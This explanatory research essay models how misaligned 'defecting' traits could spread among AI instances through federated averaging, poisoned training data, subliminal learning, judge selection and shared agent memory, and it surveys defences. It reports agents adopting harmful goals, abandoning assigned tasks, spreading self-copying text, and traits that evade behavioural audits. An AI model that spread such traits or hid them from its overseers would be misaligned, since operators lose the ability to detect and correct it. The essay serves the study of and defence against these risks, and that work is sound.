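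As with other merges, the averaging relies on a common starting point. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two small digit-recognition networks that had started from the same random weights, the result did better on the full training set than either parent. When the two networks had started from different weights, the average did badly. The clients' weights also have only one round to move apart before the server averages them, whereas Gilestro's lineages carried their differences from one generation to the next.

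### From one client to every instance

Without exchange, a trait with a 1% advantage takes several hundred generations to spread through a thousand instances. For most of that time, an operator can compare instances that have the trait with instances that don't. A pooled update skips this stage if all the instances run on the shared weights, because anything the update contains reaches all of them at the next download. A trait can then go from one carrier to a thousand in a single round, though its strength in the shared weights can still grow gradually.

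Dilution by averaging should keep a rare trait weak, but it works only if the other clients' training opposes the trait. Let x be the trait's strength in the shared model, from 0 to 1. Suppose a fraction f of clients have data that pushes x towards 1 at rate a, and the rest have data that pushes it towards 0 at rate b:

dx/dt = fa(1 − x) − (1 − f)bx

The strength settles where the two pushes balance, at x = fa/(fa + (1 − f)b). If 20% of clients push for the trait and a and b are equal, x settles at 0.2, as dilution would suggest. If b is only a tenth of a, x settles at 0.71. If b is zero, x eventually reaches 1 however few clients push for the trait, though this takes longer with fewer clients.

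This simple model suggests that safety training is especially vulnerable. Clients who train on ordinary chats do little to restore refusals that other clients have weakened, because those chats contain few requests that a model should refuse.

### Harmful clients and a filter

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage harmful clients can do to a shared language model. The experiment simulated ten clients with 500 examples each. Most clients had ordinary chats, and the rest had harmful material. In each of 100 rounds, three randomly chosen clients trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, and the server averaged them.

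The table shows how safely the final model responded to harmful requests, and higher scores are safer. The rule check searches for telltale phrases, and the judge is a language model that reads the request and the answer.

| Harmful clients | Rule check, no filter | Judge, no filter | Rule check, with filter | Judge, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 75.8 | – | – |
| 20% | 60.8 | 20.8 | 92.3 | 77.3 |
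| 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 | 91.9 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 7.3 | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 7.7 | 94.0 | 75.4 |

Two harmful clients out of ten cut the judge's score by 55 points, and three more cut it by only another 13. The simple model behaves similarly when b is a tenth of a, with x at 0.71 for 20% harmful clients and 0.91 for 50%. Sampling also matters, because when two of the ten clients are harmful and three are picked per round, about 53% of rounds include at least one harmful client, and each one picked supplies a third of that round's update. The trained model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions changed only slightly, rising from 2.7 to 3.2 with one set of ordinary chats and falling from 4.2 to 3.8 with another, so an operator who monitored only helpfulness could easily have missed the problem.

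The filter relies on a difference between the patterns that harmful and harmless training leave in the adapters. Before federated training, Tao and colleagues train a simple classifier on labelled examples of both. During federated training, the classifier uses the first layer of each client's adapter to estimate how likely the update is to be harmful. The server then multiplies the client's weight in the average by a security factor between 0 and 1. If three clients have equal amounts of data and factors of 1, 1 and 0.05, the third supplies about 2% of the update instead of 33%. If the average factor in a round is too low, the server skips the round.

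The classifier becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, because the updates stop resembling the ones it was trained on. In the version of the filter shown in the table, each client therefore trains an extra adapter, separate from the shared model and used only for this check. That version restored safety completely or almost completely by both measures. With the other set of chats and 30% harmful clients, it raised the rule score from 49.4 to 79.4, compared with 84.8 without harmful clients. Seven older defences, most of which look for statistical outliers or suspicious similarities among updates, did much worse. On the first set of chats, their rule scores at 30% harmful clients ranged from 51.5 to 61.7.

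In population terms, the filter purges before exchange. An operator purging separate instances can take time to find the carriers, because clean instances remain in the meantime. With pooled updates, the operator has one chance per round, before averaging mixes the contributions. In the example where b is a tenth of a, a filter that lets through 5% of the harmful push would lower x from 0.71 to 0.11. If nothing in the other clients' data opposes the trait, even that 5% would eventually accumulate.

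Tao and colleagues' classifier also needs labelled examples of the harm, so an operator could train one to recognise lost refusals but probably not a defecting trait that nobody has seen. The classifier must share a random seed with the clients' adapters, and it may not work with a different base model.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that needs no labels. It compares each client's changes to the model's normalisation layers, a small set of weights that rescale signals inside the network, with a record of other clients' changes. If the current clients fall into two groups, it keeps the group that deviates less. In a test with 200 clients, 40% of which trained on deliberately wrong words, the filter gave better word prediction than six alternatives. The experiment did not measure safety, and the method assumes that manipulated clients are a minority and don't disguise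 their updates. If a flawed reward had given most instances the same defecting trait, such a filter might discard the few clean updates as outliers.

### When a count matters more than a share

Traits also pass between models through training data. An operator might train the next model on transcripts from a thousand instances, and a defecting instance would then contribute transcripts rather than weights.

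A very small number of poisoned documents can be enough to implant a behavior in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the effect.

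Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide some of the effect of dilution. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents again mattered far more than their share of the text.

The reason lies in how training adds things up. Averaging a thousand models divides a lone model's change by a thousand. Training instead takes a long series of small steps, and later steps don't divide earlier ones. They weaken what the model learned earlier only if they push against it. Suppose each of k poisoned documents strengthens the response to the trigger by δ, and each of the n documents in the whole training set erodes a small fraction ε of it. With the poisoned documents spread evenly, the final strength is about

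kδ × (1 − e^(−εn))/(εn)

When εn is small, this is close to kδ, so the response depends almost only on the count k. It is close to (k/n) × δ/ε when εn is large, and then the share k/n is mainly what matters. Doubling the clean text weakens the response by about 5% at εn = 0.1 and by half at εn = 10.

A rare trigger phrase keeps ε small because ordinary documents never contain it, so they give no evidence about what should follow it. But ε isn't zero. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, a similar backdoor slowly faded. They also found that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used in a single training step. They suspect that learning the backdoor depends on the number of separate steps that include poisoned examples.

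The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples this took changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

So adding honest instances may not help an operator. If one defector writes 250 documents that tie a rare phrase to bad behaviour, doubling the fleet halves the defector's share of the data but leaves all 250 documents in place. A general habit of skipping checks would probably be easier to dilute, because every ordinary transcript in which an instance runs the check trains the model against skipping it. Souly and colleagues tested only fairly simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training.

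### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Even if an operator removes every document that shows the trait, a model trained on the rest may still pick it up. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls, yet after training it often names the owl as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues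 found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B.

A short calculation shows how this can happen when teacher and student share a base. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small weight change Δ. Its outputs on number prompts then differ from the base's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

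Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst not at all, whatever the data is about. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the part it picks up includes the love of owls. It also says nothing about a student with a different base, in which the same positions in the weights may do different things.

In the basic experiment, the teacher is given an instruction and its weights are left unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts much like a constant shift in the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce this shift.

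Small adapters seem to make transfer easier. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change answered "cat" 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. Penalties that keep the weights near their starting values also strengthened transfer, and so did adding new training examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes the need for data to the randomness of sampled outputs, which obscures the teacher's signal. New samples help cancel this noise, but repeated passes over old ones don't. An operator who pools number lists, code or reports from a large fleet may therefore make hidden transfer more likely, especially if the next generation is trained through adapters.

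Dilution can weaken subliminal traits in some mixtures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced part of a 10,000-example data set with numbers from unbiased sources. The more biased data the set contained, the more the student preferred the teacher's favorite animal. Because the total was fixed, the experiment can't show whether this effect depended on the number of biased examples or their share of the data.

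In other mixtures, clean data makes the trait stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, a student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

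Clarke and colleagues suggest that the first student could not tell whether the odd numbers went with the task or with the name. The ordinary lists showed that the task alone didn't produce them, so the student tied the trait to Michael. An operator who audits each instance's output separately could miss this effect. A test model trained only on a suspect instance's transcripts might behave normally, but the same transcripts could create a backdoor when pooled with those from other instances. The effect also occurred with misaligned behaviour, though more weakly. Mixing examples of cheating on tests with clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under the cheating prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

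Students don't always inherit the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and animals, then measured how much the student's probability of naming each alternative rose. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability rose more for some other answer than for the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher given a preference for emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A test for the exact trait that an operator found in one instance could therefore miss a closely related trait in models trained on that instance's output.

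### Ten generations of number lists

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a hidden trait lasts through a chain of models. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 number lists. They filtered out everything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. That copy wrote the lists for the next one, and so on for ten generations. Because each generation started from the original model's weights, only the numbers could carry the trait forward.

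Across three such lineages, the share of answers to animal questions that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teachers to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. If the trait had halved at each step, as under blending inheritance, the share after ten steps would have been about 0.1%.

The large first drop may be a special case, since the first teachers had learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers. Over the next nine generations, the trait lost about 10% of its strength per generation on average, and the loss slowed over time. At that average rate, a selective advantage of about 11% per generation would be enough to maintain the trait, since 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1.

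The later models had also inherited more of the trait than their behaviour showed. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had moved in the direction that the owl training had moved other teachers. By this measure, the tenth generation kept about 57% of the original shift. Without the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the internal shift remained. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model at the strongest setting, the original model mentioned owls without the system prompt in 19% of its answers on average, with a range of 7% to 35% across lineages. An operator who tested behaviour under slightly different conditions from those used in training could wrongly conclude that the trait had gone.

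The three lineages aren't a random sample. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because their teachers produced many usable number lists. In a fourth lineage, the teacher wrote mostly words, the filter removed nearly everything, and the trait died out. Owl preference is also harmless, and nothing in the experiment selected for or against it. Each model had a single teacher, so it is unknown whether hidden traits from several sources would dilute or reinforce one another in a pool.

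### Do teacher and student need a common origin?

Cloud and colleagues' experiments suggested that hidden transfer requires a shared base model. If so, an operator could block it by training each generation on data from an unrelated model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, propose that the link between an animal and certain numbers arises by chance in one model's weights, so another model has different links. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, as one would expect if meaningless connections carry the signal.

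Two other experiments found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and a student with the same base model became better at counting them. But a student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

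In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a common origin isn't strictly necessary. They ran thousands of teacher–student experiments on families of small models whose starting weights, training data and data order they could compare. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

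| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would very rarely produce so many students above every control, so transfer between unrelated models is real. It is usually tiny, although the largest gain with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. The strongest transfers between Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between different base models.

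Transfer between models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word, a common way to train a smaller model from a larger one. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the lists include probabilities for animal names, so part of the signal is fairly direct. When Tang and colleagues used only the most likely words and removed the animal names, almost nothing passed from one small model to a larger model in the same family.

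These results show that changing the base model is a useful but imperfect barrier to hidden transfer. Copies of a single model lack this protection, because hidden transfer is strongest between models that share a base.

### Training on answers that a judge prefers

Vo and colleagues' chains had no selection step, but many training pipelines have one. A model writes several answers, a judge picks the best ones, and the model trains on those. The judge may favour a particular trait by accident.

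One set of experiments in 2026 measured how strong this selection can be. The experimenter gave Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to describe their own code as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on them. Two measurements predicted the result. Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidate answers, and agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. Together they give

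change per round ≈ spread × agreement

Animal breeders use nearly the same equation, with an extra factor for how selective they are. Keeping the top two of six gives a factor of about 0.95, so leaving it out makes little difference.

Suppose a model chooses the risky gamble in half of its answers, which gives a spread of 0.5, and the judge's agreement with risk-taking is 0.05. One round raises the risky share from 50% to 52.5%. About 1.1 risky answers survive for every safe one, so s is about 0.1. That is ten times the advantage used in most of the earlier calculations, and close to the value at which the owl trait would stop declining. With an agreement of 0.2, s is 0.5.

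The forecasts worked well over short runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, measurements from the first round predicted the final value of the trait with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. Most of the remaining error arose because the judge's agreement drifted as the answers changed. In one group of runs that differed only in their random seed, this drift sent some values up and others down. The models were small, and an operator can make such a forecast only for a trait they know how to score.

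Selection stalls when the candidate answers are all alike. A pooled update can cause this by giving every instance the same trait. In one run, adding answers from the original base model restored variation and allowed the judge to shift a value that had been stuck. In another, the experimenter replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer, and risk-seeking, which had risen almost to the top of the scale, fell again.

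## Experiments with memory shared between agents

Subliminal learning needs a round of training before the student shows the trait, whereas an agent that reads notes can acquire a trait with no training at all. Most AI agents lose track of a session when it ends, so developers give them an external memory, usually text files or a searchable database. Adapted slightly from Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, the cycle runs as follows:

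1. An agent writes an entry, such as a record of a task or a lesson from it.
2. The memory software files the entry, often after a language model has shortened it or merged it with others.
3. When an agent starts a new task, the software searches for relevant entries, commonly by comparing the meaning of the task with the meaning of each entry.
4. The best matches go into the model's input, where they affect what the agent does and what it writes next.

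The agent in step 4 need not be the one in step 1, so a note about skipping a safety check can pass the habit to another instance without changing that instance's weights. Testing the weights alone would not reveal the habit.

Retrieval and persistence both affect the transfer rate β. As a rough guide,

β = w × k × a

where w is the number of such notes a carrier writes per generation, k is the number of non-carriers that retrieve each note before it disappears, and a is the chance that a reader adopts the habit. If a carrier writes one note every ten generations, three instances read it and one reader in ten adopts the habit, β is 0.03. That is enough to outweigh a copying disadvantage of 1%. If the store kept notes for only a third as long, k would fall to about 1 and β to 0.01, and the habit would stop growing.

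### Spread from agent to agent

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration, simulated up to a million agents that could read images. Each agent kept an album of recent pictures. In every round the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair asked the other about a picture from its album, and the other saved that picture. The researchers planted an altered picture that made agents produce a particular harmful sentence, and within 27 to 31 rounds almost every agent was producing that sentence. To save computing, they started the million-agent run with the picture in 1,024 albums. By their formula, starting from one album would have taken about 14 rounds longer.

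If c is the share of agents with the picture, their model is

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

where β is the chance that a carrier who asks the question passes the picture on, and γ is the chance per round that a carrier loses it. The β term is halved because only one agent in each pair can pass a picture on. This is the audit equation from the theory of contact, with forgetting in place of audits, and the picture dies out unless β is greater than 2γ.

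Album size affected both rates. In one set of runs, 54% of agents produced the sentence at round 16 when albums held two pictures, 88% when they held six and 78% when they held ten. The altered picture soon dropped out of small albums, while in large ones it competed with more pictures for retrieval.

Lee and Tiwari (2024) described text prompts that replicate between connected agents. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used seemingly unrelated text to give one agent a bias, and found that the bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening but persisting.

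*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one experiment, two agents exchanged messages for a session and then lost everything except their own files. The share of new agents whose files would carry the idea forward gives p, the chance of transmission per meeting. An idea tends to spread if each carrier meets more than 1/p others, or more than five when p is 0.2.

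Some ideas survived ten meetings in a row, but their content often changed. A call for AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real, and an argument for American dominance became remarks about computer hardware. The altered ideas spread about as well as those that kept their content. This fits the argument by Koonin and colleagues that a copied message can lose its function as long as it keeps whatever gets it copied. A defecting trait that agents pass on in their own words might likewise stop causing defection but keep spreading.

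Harmful ideas spread less easily than benign ones. In a team of coding agents, an ideology of AI supremacy took hold in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

The measurements closest to β come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026). In its simulated workplaces, each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never communicated directly, but one could read a report that another had written. The researchers planted self-copying text in a document and tracked its spread in populations of four different models. Depending on the model, 18–55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read contained the text, and assistants that read the text adopted its goal 69–100% of the time. Low exposure therefore limited the spread more than failure to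 adopt the goal did. In larger simulations, with 30 agents and three starting documents, each early carrier infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and the text reached 60–100% of agents.

These figures are probably too high for a trait that arises by accident. The researchers optimised the text to spread, and their setup restored it to full strength between readers. The chance of encountering the text also depends on how common it already is, whereas β describes the spread of a trait that is still rare.

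Spread was uneven, too. About 53% of infected agents infected nobody, compared with the roughly 40% expected if each had been equally likely to cause any given infection. The fifth of infected agents that spread it most caused 69% of the infections. As with uneven copying, this variation makes a lone carrier's line more likely to die out, so many introductions could fail before one succeeded.

In one run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing every assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the document could have infected them again.

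### Bias in stored experience

The text in those experiments told or urged its readers to pass it on. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) asked whether a bias can also spread through ordinary records of past work. One agent wrote four answers to each of 20 open-ended questions, and an evaluator picked the best. Liu used one evaluator that favoured long answers and one that did not, and put their choices into separate memory stores. A second agent then answered questions using one store or the other.

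To measure the transfer, Liu scored both sets of answers and calculated the Wasserstein distance between them, the average amount one set of scores would have to move to match the other. A distance of zero means the biased memories made no difference. For an older DeepSeek chat model, the distance was 13.2 when the store kept the answers unchanged and 2.0 when a language model had merged and summarised them. Liu gives no unit, and 13.2 is hard to reconcile with evaluator scores that are supposed to lie between 0 and 1, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing conditions.

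Liu could detect the bias when only 20% of the memories came from the biased evaluator. The Wasserstein distance was 1.2 at that share and rose steadily to 9.7 at 100%. This distance can't be negative, so a small value could be noise, but the steady rise makes that less likely. The agent read five memories at a time, so if retrieval were random, about two-thirds of its tasks would include at least one biased memory when 20% of the memories were biased.

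It is less clear whether the content of the memories or the way the software retrieved them caused the transfer. Liu tested content by picking entries from the biased store at random, and tested retrieval by rewriting the entries to remove the bias and then searching as usual. The paper's list of contributions calls content the dominant cause, but in the detailed results the two effects are about equal, with content's slightly larger. A better search method might therefore reduce the transfer without stopping it.

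Some systems did not show the effect. The distance was zero for the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Liu tested in only one run. A bias towards citing authorities did not transfer in any of the 15 controlled runs. Liu suggests that newer models may follow the task more closely than the retrieved examples. In at least some of the authority runs, there may instead have been little bias to inherit, because the candidate answers scored about the same however many authorities they cited.

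### Summaries that look clean

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied hostility in simulated online discussions. They ran 200 pairs of discussions that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. Later agents read a running summary and the message just before theirs. An automatic classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and flagged anything at 0.5 or above.

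Every summary passed the check, and those from hostile discussions averaged 0.085. Yet later agents' messages averaged 0.141 in the hostile discussions and 0.001 in the constructive ones, a gap of 0.140. Some of this gap came from the preceding message, but a gap of 0.097 remained when agents saw only the summary. The full gap was 0.140 with GPT-4o mini but only 0.015 with Llama-3.1-8B.

Cleaning worked much better before summarising than after. When Wang and colleagues removed or rewrote toxic messages before these entered the transcript and the summary, the gap fell to about 0.0005. When they applied controls to the finished summary instead, the gap was 0.086 to 0.103. The comparison somewhat favours early cleaning, because early cleaning also cleaned the messages that later agents read directly, and because late cleaning relied on a threshold that the untreated summaries never reached.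 But an operator who checks only finished summaries would face the same problem with the threshold.

Summarising removed most of the bias in Liu's experiment but concealed it in this one. A summary is shorter than the original text, so it loses the length, but hostility can survive as part of the gist. A defecting trait is probably more like hostility, because advice to skip a check fits into a one-line summary. Summarising can also strengthen a message. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which a user's claim was sometimes stored in more confident wording than the user had used.

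### What the experiments measure

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, measured whether agents adopt harmful behavior separately from whether it spreads. In 20 scenarios, they gave four AI systems either a normal task or a record of harmful work in progress to continue. The systems acted harmfully in 0–5% of the normal tasks and 40–95% of the continued ones. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to act harmfully when continuing such work than when asked for the harm directly. An agent that almost never starts to defect may therefore join in readily, though the experiment did not test whether the behavior would spread beyond the first recipient.

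Wu and colleagues also showed that data exchange can happen where an operator doesn't expect it. Using the default settings of one widely available coding-agent program, they passed data between two containers, the isolated environments in which instances run. No AI took part in this test, so it shows only that a path for the data exists.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that when agents wrote their misaligned goals to persistent storage, later agents without those goals often adopted them.

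The table compares the main experiments with the quantities in the theory.

| Experiment | Closest measure to β | Cost to carriers | Fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Chance of passing a picture on per chat | Not measured | Almost all agents, but they can lose the picture |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Encounter, adoption and new carriers per carrier | Not measured | Up to all 30 agents |
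| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Chance of transmission per meeting | Carriers abandoned tasks | Not followed |
| Wu and colleagues | Adoption after exposure | Not measured | Not followed |
| Liu | Change in a reader's answers | Not measured | Not followed |
| Wang and colleagues | Change in later agents' messages | Not measured | Not followed |

None of these experiments measured s, because none let performance decide which instances left successors. They therefore don't show whether s + β would be positive in a real fleet. Papadopoulos and colleagues did see agents drop their coding work to pursue an idea, which would presumably make an operator less likely to copy them.

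The *Share-Borne AI Virus* figures suggest that selection against carriers might have to be strong, and that a modest loss of productivity would not be enough to stop the trait from growing. If an early carrier keeps the trait and infects 1.3 others, there are 2.3 carriers by the end of the run. If the operator then copies instances together with their memories, carriers would have to be copied less than 43% as often as other instances to stop the trait from growing. With 2.1 new infections per carrier, the limit would be 32%.

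The closest test of fixation used harmless names. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had copies of GPT-4o repeatedly name the same object. At each step, one copy proposed a name and another recorded it in memory. The populations tended towards a single name even though nothing rewarded agreement. With 8 copies, the winning name varied between "Dog" and "Cat" from run to run, but with 800, a slight bias towards "Cat" consistently decided the outcome.

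Tanaka's model gives almost the same result as Kimura's. If half the population starts with each variant, p = 1/2 and Kimura's formula for haploids simplifies to

u = 1/(1 + e^(−Ns))

Tanaka's formula has the same form but replaces s with the bias, adjusted for how much each message contains and how strongly listeners respond to it. At s = 0.01, Kimura's version gives the favoured variant a 52% chance among 8 copies and a 99.97% chance among 800. The number of rounds needed to reach agreement also grew roughly in proportion to the population, as it does under neutral drift. This is good evidence that drift and selection can act on what agents remember. It doesn't test a lone defector, though, because the copies began undecided and neither name was harmful.

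### Deleting a trait from a shared store

A shared store gives operators a way to remove a trait quickly. Suppose a thousand instances each have a private copy of a bad note. An audit that catches half of the copies leaves 500 instances with the note. If all thousand instead read the same entry each time they need it, deleting it once keeps any of them from reading it again. But if the audit misses that entry, it stays available to all of them. The uneven spread in *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests checking the most widely read documents first.

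Deleting the original entry may not be enough, since agents write new entries based on old ones. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent learned new skills from records of its earlier work, and some of that work had used harmful skills. Removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. An operator can remove derived entries only if the system records which entries each new one drew on.

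Even with good records, the damage from deleting a source depends on how the agent summarises. Lin and colleagues tested a memory system that deletes every memory recorded as derived from a deleted source. When a language model summarised whole conversations at once, removing 1% of the conversational turns erased 73% of the derived memories, and the score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

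Long summaries create linkage by putting a bad note and many useful ones into the same entry. The operator then has to remove them together, much as selection without exchange has to remove a whole lineage. Short summaries let the operator remove most memories individually, which makes a defecting trait easier to purge if it is confined to a few of them.

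## Exchange observed among models in use

Researchers set up the exchange in all the experiments described so far. Developers also exchange weights and memories in their ordinary work. The largest public record of this is on Hugging Face, a website where people publish trained models for others to download and modify. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that the site had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026.

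### Family trees in a public repository

A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face can fill in a field naming its parent, the model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these fields for 1.86 million models and linked models to their listed parents. The deepest family trees had nearly 40 generations. Nobody checks the field, though, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models named no parent.

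Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, used records from February 2026 to build a larger network of 685,139 models.

| Kind of model | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 39% |
| Fine-tuned | 243,502 | 36% |
| Quantised (stored at lower precision) | 124,908 | 18% |
| Base | 61,386 | 9% |
| Merged | 14,455 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some models belong to more than one category.

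Merging is probably more common among language models than the 2% suggests. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, counted 11,594 merge links from text-generating parents, about half as many as the 22,928 fine-tuning links. The merge count exaggerates merging, because a merged model has a link to each of its parents. The data also include only 97 adapter links, so most adapters are probably missing.

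If 2% of new models had two parents and took each block of layers whole from one of them at random, r would be about 0.01 for traits in different blocks. That is above the 0.004 at which an improvement usually became separated from a harmful defecting trait in the earlier example. But Bin Adil and Aamir note that every mainstream merging method takes something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so most public merges blend traits instead of reshuffling them.

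*Model Merging* (2026) reports that open-source developers mostly merge models fine-tuned for different tasks, often without access to the tuning data. Developers without that data can't search it for signs of a defecting trait.

Some studies of lineages also leave out exchange. Laufer and colleagues excluded merges when they compared relatives, so that each model had only one parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge. In the resulting tree, a trait from the other parent would look like a new mutation.

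### Traits that change from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues followed traits that developers list in a model's description, such as its licence and languages. Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 inheritances, and 84% of the changes fit a single ordering of the 20 most common licences that runs broadly from restrictive to permissive. Fine-tuned models also list fewer languages than their parents and drift towards English.

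Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so developers seem to change models in similar ways. If each child instead changed a random 10% of its traits, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them and from its sibling in about 19%. Some of the resemblance may come from software that fills in the descriptions, since about 30% of derived models have a description containing a phrase like "automatically generated".

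Such a trend can make a trait common without selection (s = 0). If 5% of fine-tunes turned an honest model into a defecting one and none turned it back, half of all lineages would have the trait after about 14 generations.

Cebrian tracked the spread of one ability, working with images as well as text. Only 50 of the 22,928 fine-tuning links from text-generating parents led to a model labelled with this ability (0.2%), as did 12 of the 11,594 merge links (0.1%). Parents that already had the label passed it on in 66% of fine-tunes. A single parent accounted for 28% of the fine-tuning links between image-reading models. The ability therefore spread mainly by descent from a few founding models.

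A defecting trait might cross between lineages more easily than the ability to read images, which usually requires an extra network component that averaging the weights of text models can't supply. The merge figure also doesn't measure how well merging transmits that ability, because it doesn't show how many of those merges included a model that could read images.

### Shared memory in deployed assistants

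Instances of a commercial assistant usually run identical weights, so merging them by averaging would leave the weights unchanged and neither spread nor dilute a trait. The instances can still differ in their prompts, tools, memories and any tuning for particular customers, and companies now sell ways for instances to share memories.

On Anthropic's service for running agents, developers can attach a memory store to a session. Many sessions can share a store, and each can write to it by default, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. A store holds up to 10,000 entries. The feature is still in beta, but Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* names Netflix and Rakuten among its users.

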